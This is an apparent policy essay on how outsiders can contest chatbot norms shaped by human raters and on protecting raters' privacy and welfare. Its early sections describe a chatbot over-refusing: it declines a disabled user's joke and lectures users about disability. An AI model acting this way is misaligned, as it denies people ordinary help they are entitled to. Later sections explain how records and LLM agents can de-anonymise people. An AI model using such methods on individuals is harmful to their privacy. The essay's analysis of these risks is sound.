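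The cheapest useful combination is a new instruction and some relabelling. If the company has 3,000 rated answers about disability, getting five new ratings for each would take about 385 hours at PRISM's pace and cost around £4,600. The corrected labels could then go into the company's next planned round of training. A separate round would make sense only for a serious harm, such as a chatbot that kept refusing to tell disabled people about their legal rights.

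A written rule can take effect sooner, particularly if the company adds it to the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. It might read: "Use the words people use for themselves, and don't treat a mention of disability as a reason for caution." People can also cite the rule in the next complaint. But it would help little if raters kept marking the same answers as harmful, because each round of training could then teach the chatbot to break it.

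After any of these remedies, someone outside the company should repeat the test with 200 new pairs. Otherwise, the company could fix the wheelchair joke and leave the chatbot's responses about hearing aids just as awkward.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The organisation would find OpenAI's norms easier to contest because the company publishes the Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". The organisation can demand that OpenAI enforce a rule the chatbot breaks, but it has to argue for a better rule if the chatbot is following a bad one.

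The refusal to write a wheelchair joke looks like a bug. In a later edition of the Model Spec than the one used for its consultation, OpenAI (2025) tells its models never to refuse unless a higher-ranking instruction requires it, and not to avoid topics in a way that could "shut out some viewpoints from public life". It lists as a violation an answer that lectures a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The organisation could reasonably compare this to lecturing a disabled user about respect for disabled people.

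Winning that argument might not change much. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training lags behind the text and can produce behaviour that contradicts it. OpenAI treats such contradictions as serious bugs, but says it may fix them by changing either the behaviour or the document. It could therefore answer the organisation by rewriting the rule to permit the refusal. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Outsiders can send feedback, but OpenAI doesn't have to give them a decision.

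The August 2025 consultation gave outsiders a larger role, though OpenAI chose the participants and the prompts. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company changed its guidance on political content, declined to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, and postponed a decision on erotica. Some earlier changes drew on OpenAI's pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

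OpenAI used two methods to turn participants' rankings into proposals. In one, a model looked for disagreements with the Model Spec, drafted changes, and kept those that made a model's rankings agree better with people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, which allowed more subtlety but would be hard with a much larger group. OpenAI concedes that a process with so many automated parts may lack legitimacy. It also says it is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. That might make sense for rules about weapons, but it means public input has the least effect on the rules users can't override.

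The organisation couldn't have used this consultation to bring its complaint. OpenAI described its participants as varied in age, gender, race, education and use of AI, but did not mention disability. Someone could have raised the subject only if it came up in one of the prompts.

A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), made participants' reasons easier to examine by publishing about 15,000 criteria, some written by participants, for good answers to 986 prompts. People rated each criterion from −10 to 10. To score answers with the full set, the researchers multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated 10 by its author alone therefore counts for 10, while one rated 6 on average by 16 people counts for 12. A disabled participant's criterion could thus substantially affect scores in this version. A shorter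 version keeps at most four compatible criteria for each prompt and often reflects the group's dominant views.

Hitzig and colleagues then tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people. People preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, so the criteria explain only part of what people like, but they make a norm easier to dispute. Under one criterion, a parent discussing homosexuality with a child should express unconditional love. The researchers suggest that people who object to this could remove it and see whether the ranking of models changes. The organisation could do the same with a criterion that discouraged jokes about disability.

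### Anthropic and Wikibench

Public input has already led Anthropic to adopt a new principle, though Peter and Devlin point out that the company took only one of the publicly voted principles from Collective Constitutional AI into its later models. In its 2024 description of the Claude 3 models, Anthropic said this principle encourages respect for disability rights.

That was a real change, but nobody could have demanded it, and it might not help with the wheelchair joke. One rater might think respecting disabled people means joking with them as one would with anyone else, while another might think it means never joking about disability. Anthropic's current constitution says the company asks Claude models for feedback and wants to do this more formally, but it doesn't describe a procedure that would entitle a disability organisation to a decision.

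Wikibench gives a community much more control over individual labels. Kuo and colleagues built it in 2024 for Wikipedia, where AI models help find damaging edits. Volunteers label edits, see one another's labels and discuss the difficult ones on public pages. They can agree on a main label while keeping disagreements visible. The data is meant for testing AI models. Peter and Devlin value it because it preserves the uncertainty that a single combined label would hide.

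A chatbot company could publish a few thousand invented conversations about disability and let disabled people label and dispute them in the same way. It couldn't do this with real conversations, which are private. It also couldn't count on participants having the shared rules and long experience of arguing in public that Wikipedia's volunteers have. The labels would change nothing unless the company promised to train or test its models on them.

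### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms much stronger rights than any of these channels does. Under Article 20, someone whose post a platform removes, or whose account it suspends, has at least six months to complain for free. The platform must explain its decision on the complaint and can't leave that decision entirely to software. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up.

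Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for very complex disputes, and users pay little or nothing. Its decision isn't binding. If the user wins, the platform must pay the body's fees. Users can also authorise a non-profit to act for them.

| | OpenAI's consultation | Wikibench | Articles 20 and 21 |
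|---|---|---|---|
| Who can object | People OpenAI recruits | Wikipedia volunteers | Affected users and people who reported content |
| To what | Answers OpenAI selects | The label on an edit | A decision about a post or account |
| With what evidence | Rankings and reasons | The edit and public discussion | The post, the platform's rules and the law |
| Who decides | OpenAI | The community | The platform, then an independent body |
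| By when | No set deadline | No set deadline | Promptly, then usually 90 days |
| Reasons | A general report | Public discussion | A reasoned decision in each case |
| Remedy | A possible change to the Model Spec | A different label | A restored post or account, if the platform accepts the decision |

The rights in Articles 20 and 21 of the Act generally don't cover private conversations with a chatbot. They apply only to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information for their users and spread it to the public. When a chatbot refuses to write a joke, the refusal is not a user's post, and it isn't public. A chatbot's web search might count as a search engine, but the two articles don't apply to search engines. They might apply if a company removed a user's customised chatbot from a public gallery.

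The two articles deal with individual decisions, so extending them to chatbots wouldn't be enough. The wheelchair user could contest the refusal and get his joke, but the next person would get the same refusal. A law for chatbots should also let an organisation challenge a pattern across many conversations, and require the company to publish the outcome. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs case law to settle difficult cases, and published decisions on complaints could become that case law.

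### Objections from raters

Raters may notice a bad instruction long before the public does. A disabled rater who reads "Mark jokes and blunt language about protected groups as harmful" can probably guess that conversations like her own will be marked as harmful. In most pools, she must follow the instruction or risk failing a quality check, so a company shouldn't take her silence for agreement.

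The company could let raters object to any instruction while still following it. If 5% of those who used the instruction objected within a month, someone who didn't write it would have to review it and send the whole pool a reply. The company would keep the objections with the ratings so that an auditor or a complainant's representative could find them. Buyl and colleagues similarly want datasets to record raters' discretionary choices and the reasons for them.

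Raters' objections wouldn't decide the matter, but they could show that the company had been warned, which would make it difficult for the company to claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem. Raters should also be able to object to a gold label, and the company shouldn't penalize them for disagreeing with that label until it has replied to the objection.

### Pressure groups, divided publics and mixed causes

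An organised group could flood the company with complaints and win changes that most people don't want. This could work if the company counts complaints, but a thousand copies of the same complaint add nothing to the test with 200 pairs. The company should publish each serious challenge before deciding it, so that others can reply. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who repeatedly send obviously unfounded ones. Well-funded groups would still have an advantage in writing good complaints, which is another reason for a regulator to help individuals.

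Disabled people also disagree among themselves, so an organisation may speak for only some of them. Some prefer "disabled person" and others "person with a disability", and some hate jokes that others tell about themselves. The company can avoid much of this conflict by choosing a narrow remedy, such as having the chatbot use whatever words the user has chosen. But the chatbot still needs a default for users who haven't expressed a preference, and someone will dislike it. To choose the default, the company could ask a large sample of disabled people or refer the question to a standing panel. It could then publish the minority's view along with the decision.

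The objection about causes is the hardest to answer. The chatbot's caution may come partly from its original training text, partly from the ratings and partly from a filter, and even the company may be unable to separate them. If the organisation had to prove that the ratings were responsible, it would almost always lose. EU discrimination law deals with a similar problem by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to show that there was none. Here, the test results would shift the burden to the company, which could defend the behaviour on its merits or show that the test was flawed. If it could do neither, it would have to change the behaviour, even if it never found out what had caused it.

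## Privacy risks of publishing rater data

Auditors can learn much more from ratings if they know which ones came from the same person and what kind of person that was. A disability organisation would like to know how disabled raters judged jokes about disability. But publishing this information could reveal who the raters are, even if the developer withholds their names.

### Alone in the table

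Suppose a developer publishes a row for each of its 1,000 raters. The row contains a random code, the person's ratings and five facts: age band, gender, ethnic group, region and level of education. With five age bands, three gender categories, six ethnic groups, ten regions and four levels of education, the number of possible combinations is

$$5 \times 3 \times 6 \times 10 \times 4 = 3{,}600$$

That is more than three combinations, or cells, for every rater. If each rater were equally likely to fall into any cell, about 873 cells would contain at least one rater, and about 758 raters would be alone in their cells.

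Real people cluster in the common categories, which protects some of them. Suppose the ethnic groups make up 60%, 18%, 12%, 6%, 3% and 1% of the pool, and that 49% of raters are men, 49% are women and 2% are in the third category. If the other traits are evenly spread and unrelated, about 440 raters are still alone, but the risk is very unequal:

| Rater | Chance of being alone in a cell |
|---|---|
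| Man or woman in the largest ethnic group | 23% |
| Man or woman in the smallest ethnic group | 98% |
| Anyone in the third gender category | 96% |

If a rater is the only one in the table with her combination of demographic traits, a colleague or former husband who knew she had worked on the project could find her row and read every judgment she made. A stranger couldn't identify her from those traits alone, because the US has more than 260 million adults and an average combination would match over 70,000 of them.

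More precise facts also let strangers identify people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, date of birth and gender were enough to identify 87% of Americans. Unusual combinations of facts are also risky. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of software that removes identifying details from text, gives the example of a 30-year-old female chief executive, who is easier to identify than a 50-year-old male one.

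### Codes that led to names

A code protects a rater's identity only if it can't be linked to anything outside the dataset. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, identified each worker to clients by a 14-character code. UT iSchool's *Amazon's Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All* explains that these codes encouraged people to think of the workers as anonymous, and researchers sometimes shared them with their data.

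In *Mechanical Turk is Not Anonymous* (2013), Lease, Hullman and colleagues warned that the ID codes assigned to Mechanical Turk workers could expose their personal information. Amazon used the same code for a worker's customer account. According to In These Times' *Most Mechanical Turkers Are Young, College-Educated*, anyone who searched for the code online could find the worker's Amazon profile, which included wish lists, product reviews and often a real name and photo.

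It's unclear whether people can still identify a Mechanical Turk worker by searching for their code. In *Anonymizing MTurk WorkerIDs*, a worker called psadil reports searching for his own code and finding nothing, though he had only recently joined. Developers can easily avoid the problem by making up new codes. *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset about how similar people think faces look, uses random codes instead of the Mechanical Turk ones. But it also includes each rater's age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity, published with their consent, so someone who knew a rater might still recognise them.

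### Ratings as fingerprints

Removing the demographic facts as well may not be enough, because a long list of judgments can identify the person who made them. In 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed names and other identifying details, and told contestants that people probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data, even if they knew all their own ratings.

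Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that people could be identified in the ratings data Netflix had released as anonymous. Their method starts with a few ratings and approximate dates an attacker already knows about someone. It then scores every record by how well it fits, giving more weight to rarely rated films because a match on a popular film fits many people. It accepts the best match only if it scores clearly higher than the second best, which prevents most false matches when the person isn't in the data.

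Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the Netflix records, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. Narayanan and Shmatikov also matched some records with public reviews on IMDb, which revealed people's apparent political preferences from films they had rated privately on Netflix.

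Rater data can be just as distinctive. In the imaginary medication project, 1,000 raters judged 20,000 answers, with five raters assigned at random to each. If a rater mentioned one odd question to a friend, the friend could narrow her code down to five. If she mentioned two, he could pick out her code about 98% of the time without knowing how she rated either, because two people rarely get the same pair of questions.

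On a standing panel, everyone may rate the same answers, so an attacker would need to know some of a member's votes to identify her in the published data. With 500 members and questions that split the panel evenly, an average of about one other member would share her votes on any nine questions. Fifteen known votes would nearly always identify her. People with similar opinions tend to vote alike, so the attacker would usually need more, but a member who defends her votes at public meetings could reveal enough of them.

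Enlarging the pool protects raters only modestly. Narayanan and Shmatikov prove that the number of known ratings an attacker needs to identify someone grows with the logarithm of the number of people. An attacker would therefore need at most twice as many known ratings for a pool of a million as for a pool of 1,000.

### Written reasons

Raters' explanations are riskier to publish than their scores. Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI agents with web access could identify 338 people from descriptions based on their posts on Hacker News, a technology forum. The descriptions left out names and other direct identifiers. The agents identified 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The people in the test had linked their forum accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably easier to find than someone trying to stay anonymous.

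The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. An earlier attack on the same interviews, described in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), had recovered six of 24 identities. Nobody could fully verify these matches, and a description of a research project reveals more about a person than a typical comment on a chatbot's answer. But some rating projects ask people to explain how their own lives affected their judgments, and a rater who writes that she is a deaf midwife on a small island would be easy to identify.

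### What ratings can reveal

Some datasets explicitly include sensitive facts about raters. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) describes a dataset on toxic comments that records each rater's political affiliation, how important religion is to them and whether they are LGBTQ.

Leaving out raters' personal details doesn't stop people from guessing them. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) found that age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity were related to raters' judgments about fairness. A single judgment reveals very little, but if a code links all of a rater's judgments, the small clues add up. Suppose 60% of conservatives and 50% of liberals would mark a typical answer harmful, and the pool contains equal numbers of each. Someone guessing a rater's politics would be right 55% of the time from one rating, and about 84% of the time from 100 independent ratings.

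In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024), Jaggi, Murali and colleagues tried to predict raters' traits from survey answers, such as which websites they used and whether they considered toxic content a problem. They predicted gender correctly 63% of the time and race 47% of the time, but did little better than chance on some other traits. They still warn that harmless-looking questions can reveal sensitive information. That warning complicates a suggestion in *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) that developers ask about people's online preferences as a less invasive substitute for demographic questions.

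Wrong guesses about raters' opinions can also hurt them. If a rater marks jokes about a politician as harmful because the instructions tell her to, her record may make her look like one of his supporters. The developer should at least publish the instructions with the ratings, so that readers know she may not have been expressing her own opinion.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about anyone who can reasonably be identified, directly or indirectly. A company that replaces names with codes but keeps the list that connects them is still handling personal data. Article 9 bars companies from processing data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or certain kinds of research.

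Article 9 can also cover information that readers can infer. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice decided that publishing the name of an official's partner could count as processing data about sexual orientation, because readers could infer the orientation from the name. A court might take the same view of 100 ratings that together reveal someone's politics, but the case doesn't settle that.

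Consent is a weak basis for publishing rater data under the GDPR because it must be freely given, and a rater who expects to lose work if she refuses has little freedom to refuse. She can also withdraw consent later, but the developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Properly anonymous statistics avoid these problems because the GDPR doesn't apply to them.

### Leaks from data-work companies

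Raters also face risks from information that nobody meant to publish. Between 24 and 30 March 2026, an intruder used malware in the software tool LiteLLM to get into the systems of Mercor, which recruits and pays raters for AI companies. In June, Mercor told affected workers that the intruder had downloaded their personal information, and it offered them two years of free credit monitoring (*Notice of Data Breach*, 2026).

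Mercor says its March data breach affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it has no evidence of fraud (Teiss, *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*). But Fortune (2026) reported that the hacking group Lapsus$ had posted samples of what it claimed was stolen data, including apparent Slack messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. By late April, workers had filed at least seven class actions. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), the workers allege that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor disputes the claims.

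A leak of this kind could undo the protection in a dataset published years earlier. If the stolen files included the list matching names to codes, every published rating would be linked to a name. Someone other than the recruiter should therefore hold that list. Destroying it would be safer still, but then a rater who wanted to withdraw her ratings could not find them.

Companies can also reduce the risk by collecting less data. *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed complaints on 27 October 2026 about how Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, tracks its 900,000 workers. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the five complaints, filed in four countries, challenge the platform's screen monitoring and identity checks. Scale AI replied that it discloses its practices and that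 workers agree to them. No regulator had found any wrongdoing by early November. Some monitoring may help catch raters who secretly use AI, but each screenshot adds to the data a hacker could steal.

Scale AI left project files in public Google Docs that anyone with a link could read and, in some cases, edit. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found 85 such documents, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google projects. Instructions like these usually reveal nothing about individual raters, so raters' privacy isn't a reason for a developer to keep its instructions, pay rates or aggregation rule secret.

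### Larger cells

The simplest way to protect the ratings themselves is to publish only group totals and leave out any group below a minimum size, such as ten people. Suppose the medication developer publishes how often raters aged 65 or older in each country marked answers harmful. Of these 40 raters, 24 live in the US, ten in India and six in the Philippines, so the developer leaves out the Philippines. But a reader who has the overall figure and those for the other two countries can work out the missing one by subtraction. To protect the six raters in the Philippines, the developer would have to leave out India's figure as well, which would remove the figures for 16 people.

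A stricter method, k-anonymity, lets a developer publish individual rows as long as each combination of identifying traits appears in at least $k$ of them. If $k$ is ten, a man who knows his ex-wife's age, gender and region will find at least ten rows that could be hers.

Grouping raters so that ten people share the same published details doesn't protect their privacy if all ten gave the same rating. Suppose they all marked an AI's answer on how to get an abortion as harmful. A rater's ex-husband who knows she is in the group can't tell which row is hers, but he can tell how she rated the answer. If 90% of people like her share an opinion, a group of ten will be unanimous about 35% of the time. The developer could withhold the ratings of unanimous groups, but then the public wouldn't learn when every disabled rater in a group had objected to the same norm.

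Another weakness of k-anonymity, as Narayanan and Shmatikov point out, is that the developer has to decide in advance which facts an attacker might know. When each rater has a long list of ratings, an attacker might know any of them. Making every list match nine others would mean deleting or changing most of the data.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy protects people by adding random errors to published results. It guarantees that the results would be almost as likely whether or not any particular person had taken part. If $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ by one person, $M$ is the method of publishing results and $S$ is any set of possible results, then

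$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P(M(D') \in S)$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means more privacy. When epsilon is 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a person's data as without it. For a simple count, the developer can achieve this by adding noise from the Laplace distribution. The standard deviation of the noise is $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, which is about 1.4 people when epsilon is 1.

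An error of that size hardly matters for a large group. If 600 of 1,000 raters would allow the rude wheelchair joke, the published figure will typically be off by about a tenth of a percentage point. But if six of the ten wheelchair users in the pool would allow it, the published count could easily be anything from three to nine. A sample of ten already has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, so it is a poor guide to the views of wheelchair users in general.

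The privacy loss also adds up with every result the developer publishes. Each medication rater judged about 100 answers, so she affects 100 separate counts. The simplest way to keep her total epsilon at 1 is to allow 0.01 for each count, which raises the standard deviation of the noise to 141 people. Only five people rated each answer, so the counts would be meaningless. More advanced methods need less noise, but still far too much for groups of five. Differential privacy therefore works well for a few summaries of the whole pool but very badly for a table of how raters judged each answer.

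### Shorter records

A developer can also give each rater a new code for every task. In the earlier example, if the developer split a rater's 100 ratings into ten batches with separate codes, someone guessing her politics from one batch would be right about 63% of the time instead of 84%. A friend who recognised two of her ratings in one batch would learn only the other eight. The developer would have to leave out detailed demographics, though, because a rater who is the only one with her combination of traits would be easy to follow from one code to the next.

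Without persistent pseudonyms like those in PRISM, outsiders couldn't tell whether a rater had contradicted her earlier ratings, whether one careless person had produced hundreds of ratings, or whether a panel member had changed her mind.

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) urges developers to publish each rater's labels, preferably anonymously, and to include demographic information when they can do so responsibly. This is good advice for a dataset about whether reviews are positive, but it's much harder to follow for judgments about religion, sex or politics, because raters have the most to lose when those judgments are published. Outsiders also have the strongest reasons to examine ratings on these topics.

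### Supervised access

The developer can give different people different amounts of detail instead of publishing one version for everyone:

| | The public | Approved researchers | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Totals for large groups | Individual ratings, with a new code for each task | Individual ratings, with one code per person |
| Demographics | Coarse tables | Broad categories | All recorded categories |
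| Written reasons | Summaries | Edited text, which they can't copy | Full text |
| Names | No | No | No |

Researchers and auditors would work on a secure computer, and someone would check their results for groups so small that a rater could be identified before they could take the results away. The person who holds the list of names could replace the names in the payment records with the codes used in the ratings, so that auditors could compare the payments with the ratings without learning who anyone was.

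Supervised access preserves most of the detail that an audit needs, but the public has to trust the people who see the data. If the developer decides who gets access, it could turn away its critics and cite privacy as the reason. An independent body should decide instead, publish its reasons for refusals and let researchers appeal. It should also keep a record of every search, since an approved researcher could look up someone they know.

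### The smallest groups disappear first

All these protections for published figures take the most from small groups. Suppose the developer divides each group evenly into three age bands and two genders, and hides any cell with fewer than ten people. As an alternative, it could publish one noisy count for the whole group with an epsilon of 1:

| People in the group | People per cell | Published? | Standard deviation of the noise, in percentage points |
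|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 83 | Yes | 0.3 |
| 100 | 17 | Yes | 1.4 |
| 40 | 7 | No | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2 | No | 14 |

Small groups of raters may be the ones whose treatment most needs checking. Almost any table will show that a norm offends half of a large group, while objections from all ten wheelchair users could be missing. Merging them with deaf and blind raters would make the cell larger, but it could hide that only the wheelchair users objected.

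The best solution is to recruit more people from small groups and give each one less weight, as with the renters on the standing panel. With 200 wheelchair users, the same six cells would contain about 33 people each, and the noise would fall to 0.7 points. For very rare groups, finding that many people may be impossible or too expensive, and an auditor may be the only outsider who can safely examine their ratings.

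Members of a small group may want to be visible and agree to let the developer publish their votes, but this can reveal the votes of members who didn't agree. If the developer has published the total for ten wheelchair users and nine of them publish their votes, anyone can work out how the tenth voted. The developer should ask all ten before publishing the total, and withhold it if any of them objects.

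## Worker safety, retaliation and secrecy

Even when raters' names are hidden from the public, the companies that employ them usually know who rated what and can punish those who talk about it. Raters face four kinds of harm: harassment by people who blame them for a model's views, retaliation for speaking out, distress from the material they judge, and loss of work. A proposal that protects them from one of these can expose them to another.

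Much of the evidence comes from content moderators, who decide which posts a social media company should remove. Their work is the closest precedent where cases about AI raters are lacking, and the two jobs overlap. Sama, an outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi, used to moderate posts for Meta and continued to label data for Meta's AI afterwards, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). But moderators spend much of their time on violent or abusive posts, so their work is probably more distressing than rating ordinary chatbot answers.

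### Harassment

If a developer publishes the names of the people who rated its chatbot's answers about abortion, and one of those answers spreads on social media, angry readers could threaten a rater who had only followed her instructions. This risk is hard to estimate because the public rarely knows who the raters are.

Raters who speak to the press can also face blame from their colleagues. In February 2026, Swedish media reported that Kenyan workers who labelled videos from Meta's smart glasses had seen people undressing at home. Within two months, Meta had ended a large contract with Sama, and more than 1,000 people were losing their jobs. PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya* quotes a worker who said that some colleagues blamed whoever had spoken to the press.

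A standing panel with named members raises the risk of harassment more than the other three proposals. Publishing the rating instructions lowers that risk, because readers can see that the company chose the rules. Audits and complaints should add little risk if they examine the company's conduct and never identify a rater.

### Retaliation

Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, interviewed a Sama worker identified by the pseudonym Grace. Grace said that after the Swedish report, managers searched for the people who had talked, warning, "if we find you, we are going to deal with you". This is one anonymous person's account, and neither Meta nor Sama replied to Arends.

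Earlier research makes her account more believable. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) cites Fairwork, which scores companies on how they treat digital workers. Fairwork found "trade union victimisation and a broader culture of fear" at Sama, but acknowledged that managers had engaged with its findings and promised improvements.

Former moderators make similar claims in court. According to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*, Daniel Motaung alleges that Sama sacked him for trying to form a union. Another 185 moderators allege that after Sama dismissed them, a blacklist kept them from getting the same jobs at Majorel, Meta's next contractor. A Kenyan appeal court ruled in 2024 that Meta could face trial over the dismissals. The moderators' case was back before the labour court in October 2026, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators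 take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026), and their allegations remain unproven.

*Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's report for the Dutch nonprofit SOMO, cites media reports that GlobalLogic fired AI raters who had raised concerns about pay and conditions while working to improve Google's Gemini models. The timing alone doesn't prove that they were fired for complaining.

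Governments can make retaliation easier by weakening workers' legal protection. Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026) reports that Kenya's president, William Ruto, told Sama's representatives in 2024 that nobody would be able to take them to court again. In August 2026, parliament instead approved amendments that make outsourcing firms such as Sama answer workers' claims and in effect free clients such as Meta from liability.

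Kenya's government sided with companies, but a state could go further and punish individual workers, particularly if their ratings concerned politics. A rater who marked her government's account of a massacre as false could be in danger if someone connected the rating to her.

Contestation raises the risk of retaliation if it depends on raters' evidence, because so few people may have seen a particular instruction that the company could identify who disclosed it. An audit can lower the risk if the auditor interviews raters privately and never tells the supplier who said what. Publishing every version of the instructions on fixed dates can also lower it, because nobody has to leak them and the company has no reason to look for a leaker.

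### Distress

The best figures on AI raters' exposure to disturbing material come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by TechEquity, an advocacy group, and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which is part of the Communications Workers of America. Between April and July 2025, the two organizations surveyed 160 US data workers from at least 28 suppliers and interviewed 15 of them. Some respondents were raters, while others wrote content or moderated posts.

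The researchers tested the survey on union members, then advertised it on social media and through worker networks. People with complaints were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages may not be accurate for American data workers in general.

Seventy percent said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or change projects, but 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. One worker at Telus, another supplier, described videos of people dying and cats being tortured, and feared that opting out would leave them with no tasks. Sixty-two percent had no mental health support from their employer, and only 1% had a time limit on sensitive work.

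Support doesn't help much if workers don't trust it. Sama has said it offered moderators unlimited mental health support, and Meta says it requires contractors to provide trained practitioners on site. But Grace told Arends that Sama's counsellors spent their lunch breaks with senior managers. A petitioner quoted in allAfrica's *Kenya* said the former moderators were receiving no mental health care and most were getting worse. These accounts are a reason to check companies' claims that they provide counselling, but they can't show how often rating makes people ill.

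Audits and challenges can expose annotators to more harmful material, because both may require new ratings. Collecting five new judgments on each of 3,000 answers requires 15,000 more readings. That is reasonable when the answers are awkward jokes about wheelchairs but hard to justify when they describe child abuse, so the auditor should reuse existing ratings of such material wherever possible.

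Documentation lowers the risk if it states how much disturbing material a project contains and what happens to people who opt out, because workers can then decide whether to take the job. Tahlia Kirk, who writes for Google projects at the contractor Accenture, told the researchers that nobody should do sensitive work for longer than six months to a year, and that workers should then move to another role on the same pay. By that standard, a two-year term on a standing panel would be too long if the panel regularly judged graphic material.

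### Loss of work

Raters can lose work without explanation. In the same survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. A former worker on Outlier, Scale AI's rating platform, was suspended for three months for supposedly violating its guidelines. Customer support sent what looked like a template reply, and the suspension ended only after the worker wrote to a friendly manager. The worker suspected that software had flagged them by mistake.

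Publicity about bad conditions can also lead to many people losing their jobs at once. Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in April 2026 after Meta gave notice that it was ending the contract. Grace said Meta had emptied the work queues on the night the Swedish report appeared, and that workers heard the report was the reason. According to PressAfrik, Sama's management never linked the two. The lawsuits may also have made Sama an unattractive partner long before the report.

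Google ended its contract with the supplier Appen in 2024, a year after American raters on the project won a raise from $10 to about $14 an hour. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would give the work to new suppliers. It had provided about 30% of Appen's revenue, and Appen cut at least 100 of its direct employees. Silva couldn't establish how many raters lost work.

External audit has the same weakness. If an auditor reports that a supplier removed raters unfairly, the developer can drop the supplier, which punishes all its workers for what the supplier did. Successful complaints about a norm could have the same effect. The developer should therefore have to first try to fix the problem with the supplier, and give workers notice and severance pay if that fails. Such terms are realistic, since in 2024 AWU-CWA negotiated 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks' severance for Accenture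 staff working on Google's help pages.

Documentation can reduce unexplained suspensions if it lists the grounds for removing raters and the number removed on each ground. Fixed terms protect members of a standing panel, but most raters would still work outside it.

### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to ask raters to keep some things secret. Project Lily's raters, for example, should not post users' conversations online. Clients also want to keep their plans from competitors. After Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale AI in 2025, Google cut ties with Scale AI, reportedly to stop Meta from learning about Google's strategy and data. Scale AI says it remains independent.

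Confidentiality can also protect raters, since strangers can't harass people they can't identify. This is a reason for the company to keep raters' names private, but not to stop them from talking about their work.

In practice, confidentiality agreements cover more than users' data. In *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, Dias (2026) reports that Appen tells workers not to discuss confidential information in outside groups or chats, and that its training materials are also confidential. Raters who suspected an instruction was harmful could therefore discuss it with each other only on a channel Appen provides.

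Dias learned how Brazilian workers checked facts for Meta through Appen because she contacted them directly and joined their groups. They had to classify 40 posts an hour, or about one every 90 seconds, including posts about politics and deadly floods. Many used ChatGPT to help. Meta and Appen declined to answer her questions about the work.

Raters in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey described problems that users of the resulting models would want to know about. One evaluator had seen model output with a claim the evaluator knew to be false, that the supplement ginkgo could control tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder. Andrew Lauzon, a senior rater at GlobalLogic, said in a video interview that the company told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, even though they were helping to improve Google's models. Raters who did this could repeat Gemini's errors in their own judgments.

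Bad instructions may be common. Half of the respondents found the standards for staying in good standing somewhat unclear, and another 36% found them very unclear. More than 80% said they at least sometimes got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A fact checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions caused three quarters of all unusable work. That is one person's guess, but companies could test it more easily if raters could speak openly.

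The smart glasses case shows how confidentiality can harm the people it is supposed to protect. People who wore the glasses may not have known that anyone could watch their videos. The workers broke their confidentiality agreements by describing what they had seen, but they could warn wearers without identifying anyone in the footage.

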